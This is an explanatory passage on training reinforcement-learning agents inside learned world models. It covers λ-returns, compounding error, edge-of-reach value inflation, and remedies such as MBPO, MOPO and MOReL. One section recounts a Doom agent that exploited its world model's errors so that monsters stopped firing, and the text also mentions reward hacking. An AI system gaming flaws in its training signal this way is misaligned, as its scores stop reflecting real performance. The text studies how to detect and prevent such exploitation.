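The difference in the last column estimates the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual choice in that state. The action that broke the brick earned a point, but its advantage is negative because the return was 2.26 and the value network had estimated 2.5 for that state. Training will therefore make that action slightly less likely.

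The λ-return is a weighted average of estimates that use different numbers of rewards. From x₀, one reward plus the value of x₁ gives 2.25, two rewards plus the value of x₂ give 1.71, and all three rewards plus the value of x₃ give about 2.36. With λ = 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average is again 2.14. DIAMOND uses λ = 0.95, which puts about half the weight on the estimate that uses all 15 rewards.

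These numbers can be far off if the model misses the end of a game. Suppose that in the real game the ball drops past the paddle just after the brick breaks, and the agent loses its last life. A correct model would set d₁ = 1, which reduces Λ₁ to 1 and Λ₀ to about 1.58. A model that misses the ending leaves Λ₀ at 2.14, about a third too high.

The λ-returns then train both networks through two losses:

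L_V = E Σₜ ( V(xₜ) − Λₜ )²

L_π = −E Σₜ [ (Λₜ − V(xₜ)) · ln π(aₜ | x≤ₜ) + η · entropy ]

The value loss moves each estimate towards its λ-return, treated as a fixed target. The policy loss, known as REINFORCE, raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A small entropy bonus (η = 0.001 in DIAMOND) rewards randomness in the policy's choices, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. REINFORCE needs fresh rollouts from the current policy at every update. That would be wasteful in a slow game, but a world model can generate as many as the available compute allows.

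### Why rollouts start from recorded states

If every 15-step rollout began at the start of the game, the agent would practise only the opening. Longer rollouts would not fully solve this. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that compounding errors make the later states of a game hard to reach from its start, so they draw starting points from any moment in the recordings. In Minecraft, this lets an agent practise mining next to a diamond long before it could reach one on its own.

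Starting a rollout from a recorded state gives the model a correct input for its first prediction, because the game produced that state. The state has to come with a few earlier frames, because one frame doesn't show movement. In DIAMOND, the networks with a longer memory process those frames before the rollout begins. Earlier Dreamer agents started more than one rollout from each recorded context, but Dreamer 4 starts only one, which saves memory and gives each update a wider variety of situations.

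This arrangement also keeps the agent within H steps of something a recorded player saw, so during training it won't encounter a level or strategy that no recording comes near.

### How far to roll, and what stands in for the rest

The horizon determines how much of a score comes from generated rewards and how much from the value network. With λ = 1, the score for the starting state is

r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H₋₁ + γᴴ V(x_H)

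Model errors affect the rewards and tend to grow as the rollout gets longer. The last term estimates the return beyond the horizon, so errors in the value network affect it. Ni and colleagues point out that a longer rollout shrinks this term, because γᴴ falls as H rises.

At the usual settings, the value network still supplies most of the score. DIAMOND uses γ = 0.985 and 15-step rollouts, so γᴴ, the discount on the value estimate at the end of a rollout of H steps, is 0.80. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997 and 16 steps, which gives 0.95. A 512-step rollout with DreamerV3's γ would lower it to 0.21.

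An agent can learn long tasks from short rollouts because value estimates pass information about rewards back to earlier states. A 16-step rollout covers less than 0.1% of the actions needed to find a diamond in Minecraft. But when rollouts start just before a reward, the value network learns to give those starting states high values. Rollouts that end in those states then raise the estimates for earlier ones, and so on back through the game. Sutton's maze agent learned its route backwards from the goal in much the same way.

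At the start of training, the value estimates are close to arbitrary. Hafner and colleagues found that large random predictions from the reward and value networks could delay learning, so in DreamerV3 they start the output weights of both at zero. They also train the value network partly on recorded sequences, to help in games whose rewards are hard to predict. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) describes a similar precaution for an agent that keeps collecting real data. Its value network first learns from real experience while the policy and world model stay fixed, and only then begins to guide the policy.

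The backward flow of information fails if rollouts end in states whose values training never updates. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in offline methods that use very short rollouts. Suppose every rollout has five steps, and a state lies exactly five steps from the nearest recorded state. The agent can reach that state but never act from it, so training uses the state's value as a target but never corrects it. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the states before it.

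To test whether model errors were the only problem, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. The agents should then have improved, but the existing methods failed in most of the simulated robot environments. With a learned model, the agents' value estimates had risen so high that inflated rewards could explain them only if those rewards were around 100 million, yet the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Offline methods usually subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain, and this penalty falls to zero when the model is perfect. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties had been hiding the problem.

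Unlike most offline work, the method of Ni and colleagues, NEUBAY, uses long rollouts with no penalty. It trains 100 models and stops a rollout when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. On most of the longer tasks, the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Stopping rollouts sooner, at the 90th percentile of the differences in the recorded data, cut the average score on walking tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. The value estimates in the failed runs were far too high, which fits the argument that short rollouts rely too heavily on the value network.

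This result is hard to apply to games on screen, because the states in these tests are short lists of numbers, and training 100 models that generate images would take a great deal of computation. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset on scores in the real environment, as is common, so the experiments were not strictly offline. On the walking tasks, the best competing method, which does use a penalty, averaged 83.6.

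### Generating a fixed dataset instead

In the other approach, used in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, an ordinary offline algorithm trains the agent on a batch of transitions generated in advance without the agent's involvement.

An agent's performance depends heavily on the quality of the generator. On one dataset from a running robot, Lu and colleagues compared their diffusion model with a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator. Agents trained on the diffusion model's output scored about 46 with either of two offline algorithms, while those trained on output from the other two generators scored between 15 and 27. Generated data helped most when real data was scarce. On one walking task, agents came close to their usual scores when the generator had learned from only 3% of the recordings.

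A faithful generator is limited because it also reproduces the recorded players' mistakes. Two methods from late 2026 are designed to generate better behaviour than their training data contains, though neither was tested mainly on games.

Campa, Das and Das (2026), in *FAST*, generate a transition in five stages. A standard rule of probability allows this:

p(s, a, s′, r, d) = p(s) · p(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′) · p(d | s, a, s′, r)

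The FaST system samples a state, then an action for that state, and then predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. Each stage has its own model, suited to what it predicts. For example, a simulated robot's episode ends when the robot's body height or angle crosses a fixed limit, so FaST predicts endings with decision trees, which handle sharp thresholds well.

The tests covered nine datasets of walking robots and three of mazes, with two offline algorithms. Agents trained only on FaST's transitions scored about as well as those trained on the output of *Synthetic Experience Replay*. FaST generated a million transitions in 18.6 seconds, about 93 times as fast as *Synthetic Experience Replay*, but its generator took three times as long to train.

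Separate stages also let FaST improve the actions without changing the states. For each generated state, it draws ten candidate actions and keeps the one with the highest advantage, according to a value function trained on the recordings. It then generates the consequences of that action. On recordings of middling behaviour, agents trained on this data beat agents trained on the real recordings in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 8.9 points on average across all 12. (On this scale, 100 is roughly expert performance.)

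When the data mixed middling and expert behaviour, the same procedure sometimes lowered scores. The running robot's score fell from 88.6 on the real data to 65.8 with one algorithm, and from 93.1 to 71.2 with the other. Keeping only the best fifth of a larger generated batch failed in the same cases, so Campa and colleagues attribute the problem to the advantage estimates that both methods rely on. They suspect that a value function trained on a mixture can rank the weaker policy's actions above the expert's. They make no claims about image data.

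de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, do use images, of a robot arm moving objects. Their method, CGSE, works with a frozen world model that predicts compressed codes, and it keeps only one-step predictions. One model step covers five video frames. After one step, the model's average error was 3.40, and after two it was 6.10, while two typical states are about 7.4 apart. After five steps, the error reached 11.80, which means that the predicted state was further from the true one than an unrelated state would typically be.

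CGSE starts from a recorded state and samples 32 candidate actions from an offline policy. It adjusts each action slightly in the direction that increases the value network's estimate, compares the results by simulating two steps ahead in the model, and keeps the best one. Then it stores the state, the chosen action and the predicted next state. The agent learns to imitate a mixture of these actions and the recorded ones. Generation continues from the predicted state, so some error can still build up, but the agent never learns from a predicted reward.

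Across three tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. Most of the gain came from the simplest task, moving a single cube, where success went from 84.0% to 90.7%. The gains on the other two were within the normal variation between training runs.

The world model itself may have contributed little. On the cube task, the agent's success rate was 89.3% when it chose actions with the value network alone, without looking ahead in the model, and 90.9% with the full method in the same test. With three runs each, that difference could easily be chance. When the researchers also trained the value network on generated transitions, success fell to 30.7% and varied widely between runs. That version changed several things at once, so the cause isn't clear, but the result is a reason for caution about learning values from generated data.

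### Actions that the recordings lack

The two routes differ most when the agent wants to do something that no recorded player did. Many offline algorithms learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, with an update like this:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but the new policy chooses the next action, π(s′). Suppose every recorded Breakout player moves right when the ball falls to the right. The data then has no example of moving left in that position, so nothing corrects the network's estimate of that action's value. If the estimate is too high, the policy will start moving left, and the error will spread to earlier states. Generating more data doesn't necessarily help, since even FaST's ten candidate actions come from a model of the recorded behaviour.

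In a rollout, the agent can try moving left and see the ball drop. But the model's training data has no example of that exact situation, so the agent is learning from a prediction that was never checked against the data. The prediction may well be right, since the training data shows the paddle moving left from other positions.

Alonso and colleagues saw such predictions go wrong when they gave DIAMOND's video model unusual actions. In *Counter-Strike*, they made the player look straight down where a human player would be very unlikely to do so. After a few frames, the scene jumped to a different part of the map, where looking down made more sense. In a version trained on motorway driving, pressing "slow down" brought the traffic ahead to a standstill, so the car in front got closer. Drivers in the recordings presumably slowed down when the traffic did, and the model had reversed cause and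 effect, so an agent trained in it could learn that braking is dangerous.

Researchers can filter the transitions in a fixed dataset before training and reuse them for many agents. Rollouts, however, follow the current policy, so they change with every update. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that errors in these rollouts compound along the paths the policy takes.

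Many methods combine generated and real data. The offline methods that Sims and colleagues examined train on a mixture of rollouts and recordings, and Ni and colleagues had to tune the share of real data for each dataset, from 5% to 95%. Training on rollouts has also spread beyond games and robots. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained an agent for computer tasks inside a language model that simulates the computer's responses, which raised the agent's score on one benchmark from 65.4 to 69.7.

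## Why small prediction errors can produce a bad agent

Suppose a world model predicts the next state of Breakout correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that a 15-step rollout is right at every step is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. This falls to 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Researchers call this growth of error along a rollout "compounding error".

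Real errors don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Some are harmless, such as a brick in the wrong shade. Others make later errors more likely because they become part of the model's next input. Ni and colleagues measured how errors grew in learned models of a simulated running robot by starting the models from recorded states and letting them continue from their own predictions. The predicted states began to grow uncontrollably after about ten steps in models without layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, but stayed within bounds in models with it.

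How fast an error grows also depends on the game. Imagine two copies of a game that start in the same state, one following the real rules and the other following the model. Let eₜ be the distance between their states after t steps, and ε_dyn the largest error the model can make in one step. Timor and colleagues show that

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L_f (1 + L_π) eₜ + ε_dyn

The dynamics constant L_f limits how far apart two similar situations can move in one step of the game. The policy constant L_π limits how much the agent's action changes when the state changes slightly. If L_f (1 + L_π) is 0.75, old errors shrink at every step, and the total error never exceeds four times ε_dyn. If it is 1.1, old errors can grow. With ε_dyn = 0.01, the upper limit on the total error is then 0.32 after 15 steps and about 1,400 after 100.

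### From errors per step to errors in the return

An agent's training depends on returns, so the useful question is how far the return in the model can be from the real one. For a policy π, Timor and colleagues prove this bound on the gap between the real game M and the model M̂:

| J(π, M) − J(π, M̂) | ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

The first term covers errors in predicted rewards. Dividing the largest such error, ε_rew, by 1 − γ adds it up over a whole game, with later steps discounted. The second term covers errors in predicted states, which affect the return because the agent collects rewards in the wrong states. The constant L_r limits how much the reward can change when the state and action change slightly. The factor 1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π) accounts for state errors compounding from one step to the next.

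Take a discount factor of 0.9, a dynamics constant of 0.5, a policy constant of 0.5, a reward constant of 1, and both errors equal to 0.01:

Reward term: 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10

State term: 0.01 × (0.9 × 1 × 1.5) / (0.1 × 0.325) ≈ 0.42

The bound is about 0.52, or 52 times the error in a single step. An error in the predicted state has about four times the effect here of a reward error of the same size. State errors may also be harder to reduce. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about nine but the state error by only about 20%.

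The bound is very sensitive to the dynamics constant. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the bound to about 2.55 with the same errors. At 0.75, γ L_f (1 + L_π) is greater than 1 and the bound no longer applies. It probably doesn't apply to many arcade games either. In Breakout, when the ball is at the edge of the paddle, a one-pixel difference determines whether the ball bounces or the player loses a life, so the dynamics constant is very large.

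Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 configurations, each with a simple mathematical system, a policy, and a deliberately perturbed copy of the system as the model. The bound held in every configuration, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap, and in a few cases it was almost exact. A bound of 0.52 could therefore mean an actual gap of 0.008 or nearly 0.52.

For this reason, the bound isn't enough to determine whether a particular model is good enough to train an agent. A model with a large bound may still be good, and a model with a lower bound than another may still have the larger gap. The bound also doesn't show which of two policies is better unless their returns in the model are far apart. In the example, each return could be wrong by 0.52, so the two would have to differ by more than about 1.03.

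A fixed set of recordings is also not enough to measure ε_dyn or ε_rew, because both are the largest errors over all states and actions, including those that no recording contains. Researchers can measure the average error on recorded states, but this may be far smaller.

### Why training finds the errors

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high return in the model, so agents don't visit states at random. This makes the difference between average and worst error matter more than it would if they did.

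The effect of prediction errors also depends on whether they cancel out. Timor and colleagues prove that if the errors in the rewards are random and average zero, REINFORCE still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the noise. For a brick worth 1, a reward predictor that gives 0.8 or 1.2 equally often would do little harm. Extra rollouts don't help if the errors are systematic. If the predictor adds 0.1 whenever the paddle touches the left wall, the agent learns to stay there, however many rollouts it gets. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so its errors tend to be systematic.

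Errors that average zero still make an agent overestimate the action it chooses, because it chooses the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 5, and a network estimates each value with a random error between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 5.82.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the general formula, which it credits to Thrun and Schwartz (1993). With m actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the value that training aims for is too high by up to

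γ ε (m − 1) / (m + 1)

Before discounting, the overestimate is 0.33 ε for two actions, 0.82 ε for ten and 0.89 ε for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this effect maximisation bias and notes that it also occurs in deep Q-networks, a standard type of Atari agent.

The overestimate does harm when the agent decides whether to enter this state, not when it chooses among the ten actions, which are equally good. If the agent can go either to this state or to one whose value it correctly estimates at 5.5, it will usually choose this one and lose half a point. The bias also builds up as values pass back through the game. If new errors of the same size arise at every later state, then with γ = 0.9 the overestimate grows to about 7.4, which is more than the true value.

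The same selection can happen with a world model's predictions, but among many more alternatives. With three actions and 15 steps, there are over 14 million possible sequences of actions. Training tries only some of them, but it keeps shifting the policy towards those that score best in the model, and an error in the agent's favour raises the score. The trained agent can therefore end up in situations where the model's predictions are close to their worst, even though the average error on recorded play is small. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems, likewise explains that errors accumulate along imagined rollouts and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The second problem is usually called model exploitation.

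### How accurate a model has to be to rule it out

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ that it ranks in the wrong order:

J(π, M) > J(π′, M), but J(π′, M̂) > J(π, M̂)

The paper proves that a model will almost unavoidably rank some policies in the wrong order in games with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, even over a small range, the model will reverse the real game's ranking of at least one pair of policies unless it matches that ranking exactly, including ties. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which every policy earns the same return. The result holds even if the agent considers only near-optimal policies.

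If a small change to a policy raises its return in the model but lowers its real return, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Reversed pairs would be absent only if the two returns rose and fell together under every small change to every policy, and then they would rank all policies identically.

Limiting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function without doing what its designers wanted. Earlier work showed that, for a finite list of policies, a different but safe reward function exists under mild conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim for world models.

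These results show only that a reversed pair exists. The difference in return may be tiny, and training may never come across it. The paper therefore also asks when a model can reverse two policies by more than some margin ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any state and action. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as

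1 / (1 − γ) ≤ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. It depends on the discount factor and is separate from rollout length.

If a model of a deterministic game is right 99% of the time in every situation, δ is 0.01. With a margin of one point, the right side is 11, so the guarantee holds only for discount factors up to about 0.91. Atari agents use much higher ones, such as 0.985 in DIAMOND and 0.997 in DreamerV3. For the same guarantee, the model could be wrong at most once in about 4,300 predictions at 0.985 and once in about 110,000 at 0.997.

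The limit is tight, so in the worst case a slightly longer effective horizon permits such a reversal. Ordinary models may fall far short of these standards and still rank the policies that matter correctly, but low prediction error alone isn't enough to establish that they do.

### The Doom agent that stopped monsters from firing

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, "model exploitation" became an established term only after Ha and Schmidhuber described a striking example in 2018. Their experiment used Take Cover, a scenario in the shooter Doom, run on the research platform VizDoom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, which the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the task.

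Ha and Schmidhuber trained their autoencoder and memory network on 10,000 games of random play. Here the memory network also predicted whether the player would die. The agent was a single layer with only 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm tested sets of weights inside the frozen model and built new sets from those whose agents survived longest.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither manoeuvre works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, says that "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network."

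Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why this was easy. The agent's movements took the model into situations far from its training data, where its predictions were wrong. The agent also received the memory network's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model generates what happens next. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of only the screen.

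To remedy this, they made the model more random. The memory network predicts several possible next codes, each with a probability. For example, a monster may or may not fire. At a low setting of a parameter called the temperature, the model nearly always generates the most likely outcome. Raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common. The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it on 100 real games. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread after the ± sign.

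| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents had almost perfect scores in the model and did slightly worse than random play in the real game. These results are not the best evidence of exploitation, although they show the largest gaps between the two scores. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms. At 0.50, as Ha and Schmidhuber note in an interactive version of the paper, fireballs were still rare. Because the model was wrong for every policy, almost any policy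 would have scored well in it, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge and did not need to search for the model's weaknesses.

The result at temperature 1.00 fits exploitation of the model better. The monsters did fire, and the agent survived 277 steps longer in the model than in the real game. The interactive version also notes that at this temperature the agent can still occasionally put out fireballs as they form.

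At a temperature of 1.15, the agent instead did better in the real game than in the model. The added randomness had made the model harder than Doom itself, with fireballs that changed course and deaths that had no visible cause. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the agent learned less, although its scores in the real game varied much less from game to game.

Scores in the model fall as the temperature rises, so they cannot show that 1.15 is the best setting. Finding that setting requires real scores, so the score of 1,092 is not a strictly offline result.

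Researchers don't always find exploitation when they look for it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that optimises actions inside a learned model while the agent is acting. On a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon probably explains this, and that replanning at every step may also help. A pendulum is far easier to model than a room of monsters, and an agent trained in imagination doesn't usually get to correct its plan against the real environment during training.

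### Inflated values without any model error

Sims and colleagues argue that much of the failure in offline training comes from the edge-of-reach problem rather than from model errors, which are the usual explanation. An agent can reach some states only on the last step of a short rollout, and training never corrects the values of those states. Their evidence is that existing methods still failed with the simulator's true dynamics.

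An error in one of these values hardly shrinks as it passes back through a rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in the final state adds about 96 to the estimate four steps earlier. Maximisation then selects the overestimates, as it did with the ten actions, and later updates build on them. In one set of runs, the value estimates exceeded ten billion.

Sims and colleagues isolated the effect in a deliberately simple world, where an agent moves on a flat plane and its next position is its current position plus its action. Rollouts start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The agent trained on the exact rules and improved for about 25 rounds. Then it began to drift towards places it had no data about, and after about 160 rounds its performance collapsed. Under the final policy, the agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary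 point beyond the reach of its earlier steps. When the researchers supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics sharply lowered scores for some simulated robots but not all, although the paper's summary describes the existing methods as failing completely. On recordings of middling behaviour, a two-legged walker's score fell from 87.7 with the learned model to 7.2 with the true dynamics, and a one-legged hopper's fell from 106.6 to 17.2. The score for the half-cheetah, a running robot, fell only from 74.6 to 72.2.

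The rewards in the learned models were far too small to explain the inflated values. On three datasets they averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 per step, no higher than the true rewards of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96.

### How much of the usual account survives

The two explanations concern different parts of one overestimate. If V is the value network's estimate of the return from the starting states, then

V − J(π, M) = [ V − J(π, M̂) ] + [ J(π, M̂) − J(π, M) ]

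The first bracket, the value gap, is the difference between the return the network estimates and the return the policy would get in the model. The second, the model gap, is the difference between the policy's return in the model and its return in the real game. The edge-of-reach problem inflates the value gap, and model exploitation inflates the model gap. Suppose the network estimates a return of 50, but the policy gets 12 in the model and 10 in the real game. The value gap is 38 and the model gap is 2, so a better model would barely help.

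Neither model errors nor the edge-of-reach problem can explain every failure. When Sims and colleagues used the true dynamics, the model gap was zero by construction, so model errors can't explain those failures. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment had no value gap, because their evolutionary algorithm scored whole imagined games by survival time and used no value network. The edge-of-reach problem therefore can't explain why an agent survived 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the game.

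The distinction is useful because researchers can measure the value gap offline, by running the policy through long rollouts in the model and comparing the policy's return with the network's estimate. They need the real game to measure the model gap.

On the standard robot benchmarks, the evidence favours Sims and colleagues' explanation. Ni and colleagues used learned models rather than perfect ones, and the failures they saw when they cut rollouts short support it. At the strictest threshold, their agents scored 5 or less on 16 datasets. But model errors probably mattered in some cases. On one hopper dataset, penalising uncertain predictions raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, even though the rollouts were already long. The penalty may also have held down inflated values, so the gain can't be cleanly attributed to correcting for model errors.

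Sims and colleagues limit their claim because the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, which leaves an agent few errors to exploit. They expect a mix of the two problems in other environments. Choosing a rollout length also involves a tradeoff, because a change that reduces one problem can worsen the other. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes this tradeoff for long tasks.

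Games played from the screen are harder to model than robots described by a short list of numbers, so model errors, the usual explanation for bad agents, should matter more there. In their closest test to this setting, Sims and colleagues used images of two simulated robots and an offline version of DreamerV2. Their correction for inflated values raised the average score over eight datasets from 35.5 to 37.6. It helped on six datasets and hurt on two, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They also kept a penalty for model uncertainty because agents did better with it. Since the correction already dealt with inflated values, the penalty's extra benefit suggests that errors in the image model also did harm.

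## Ways to keep an agent from exploiting the model's errors

The most direct way to stop an agent from exploiting an error in the model is to let the agent fail in the real game and retrain the model on the result, as refreshed-model training does. Offline training doesn't allow play in the real game, so an error that the agent has learned to exploit stays in the model until the final test. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) gives this as a reason to keep an offline agent close to its data.

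The remedies that remain leave the model's errors in place and reduce what an agent can gain from them.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). It starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops it after k steps, which gives errors little time to compound. The drawback is that the starting points come from earlier players, who may have visited different states from the new agent. The paper's bound on the real return includes both effects, and it simplifies to

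J(π, M) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2 r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here J_branch is the return under this scheme, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The term ε_π measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of the earlier players, and ε_m is the model's error in the states that the agent now visits. An extra step improves the bound only while γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m were 0.10 or more, no rollout would improve the bound.

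Nobody can measure ε_m offline, because it depends on states outside the recordings. If researchers substitute a worst-case estimate, the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes. The error grew more slowly in models trained on more data, which supports using short rollouts.

On a simulated one-legged hopper, MBPO worked best when its rollouts lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training. One-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Returns in the model closely tracked real returns, so the agent was probably not exploiting the model. But MBPO kept collecting real data throughout training. When other researchers ran it offline on 12 standard robot datasets, its average score was 23.5, slightly below behaviour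 cloning's 25.1.

Short rollouts also rely heavily on the value network, which leads to the edge-of-reach problem. Without a value estimate for what follows the rollout, the agent learns a policy that doesn't account for the future, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows for the extreme case. Some later methods vary the rollout length instead. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts it to where the model seems reliable, and *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) stops a rollout when five prediction networks disagree by more than a fixed threshold.

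### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept MBPO's short rollouts and changed the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The agent receives the predicted reward r̂ minus an estimate u of the model's error, multiplied by a weight λ.

Take Breakout with made-up numbers. Ordinary play earns 0.30 points per step, both in the model and in the real game, and has an uncertainty of 0.05. The agent discovers that if it keeps the paddle against the left wall, the model awards points for bricks that never broke. This earns 0.50 per step in the model but 0.10 in the real game, and its uncertainty is 0.45. The penalised rewards are:

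Ordinary play: 0.30 − 0.05λ

Exploit: 0.50 − 0.45λ

The exploit has a false advantage of 0.20 and an extra penalty of 0.40λ, so it scores lower than ordinary play once λ exceeds 0.5. At λ = 1, ordinary play scores 0.25 and the exploit scores 0.05. But if the exploit's uncertainty were 0.05, the same as ordinary play's, both would receive the same penalty, and no value of λ would remove the false advantage.

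MOPO guarantees that the penalised return in the model never exceeds the real return, provided that the uncertainty estimate u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and the penalty weight λ is large enough. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theoretical value of λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would reduce the reward by 0.99. In practice, researchers tune λ, and MOPO's estimate of u isn't guaranteed to be as large as the true error. MOPO trains several networks that each predict the next state and a margin of noise, and uses the largest margin as u.

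Even so, the penalty can work well. In one test, the recordings showed a half-cheetah robot running, and the researchers changed the rewards so that the agent had to learn to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, the scores were 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without.

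MOPO also failed badly on one dataset, recordings of a hopper that mixed middling and expert behaviour. It scored 23.7, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0 and behaviour cloning scored 111.9. In theory, MOPO should do roughly as well as the recorded behaviour whenever uncertainty about that behaviour is low, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed.

A penalty can also do harm if the model already underestimates the reward. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), on games and tasks with several agents, leaves the rewards unchanged and trains less often on generated data with high uncertainty.

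### Ending the episode where models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four models on the same data, each starting from different random weights. If their predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every later step.

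MOReL's guarantee depends on how accurate the model is wherever the rollout is allowed to continue. If its error there is at most α, and it starts games from the right states, the return in the modified model can exceed the real return by at most

2γ R_max α / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an error of α = 0.01 allows a gap of 198. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so the largest possible gap is 200 and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. An α of 0.0001 would reduce the gap to about 2. The practical version relies on agreement among four models, which doesn't prove that they are accurate, so it doesn't check α.

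In experiments, the cut-off made training more stable. Agents trained in an unmodified model at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but their real scores could drop quickly after a few hundred updates on three of the four simulated robots. With the cut-off, scores kept rising almost steadily, and the agents' return in the model never rose far above their real return.

Unlike MOPO's penalty, the cut-off stops an agent from crossing a short uncertain stretch and returning to familiar states. The size of the negative reward also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout with a reward of zero instead. In a game like Pong, where each lost point gives −1, a losing agent could then improve its score in the model by heading for an unknown state and ending the rollout early.

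### Why models can agree and all be wrong

Suppose four models predict the Breakout ball's horizontal position as 40, 41, 40 and 47. MOReL measures their disagreement as the largest gap between any two predictions, which is 7. Ni and colleagues use the standard deviation, which is 2.9. For models that output probability distributions, *IPD* (2026) uses a divergence between the distributions.

Disagreement is meant to measure the models' uncertainty separately from randomness in the game. If a monster fires half the time, well-trained models should all predict a 50% chance, so their disagreement should be close to zero. MOPO's noise margin combines the two, so it can also penalise an agent for entering a situation that is random but accurately modelled.

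The models' predictions differ where the recordings are sparse and their random starting weights lead them to generalize differently. If the recordings lead all the models to the same wrong rule, their predictions match, and a penalty based on disagreement won't discourage the agent from exploiting the error. For example, five models trained on the same *Counter-Strike* recordings would probably all let players jump again in mid-air.

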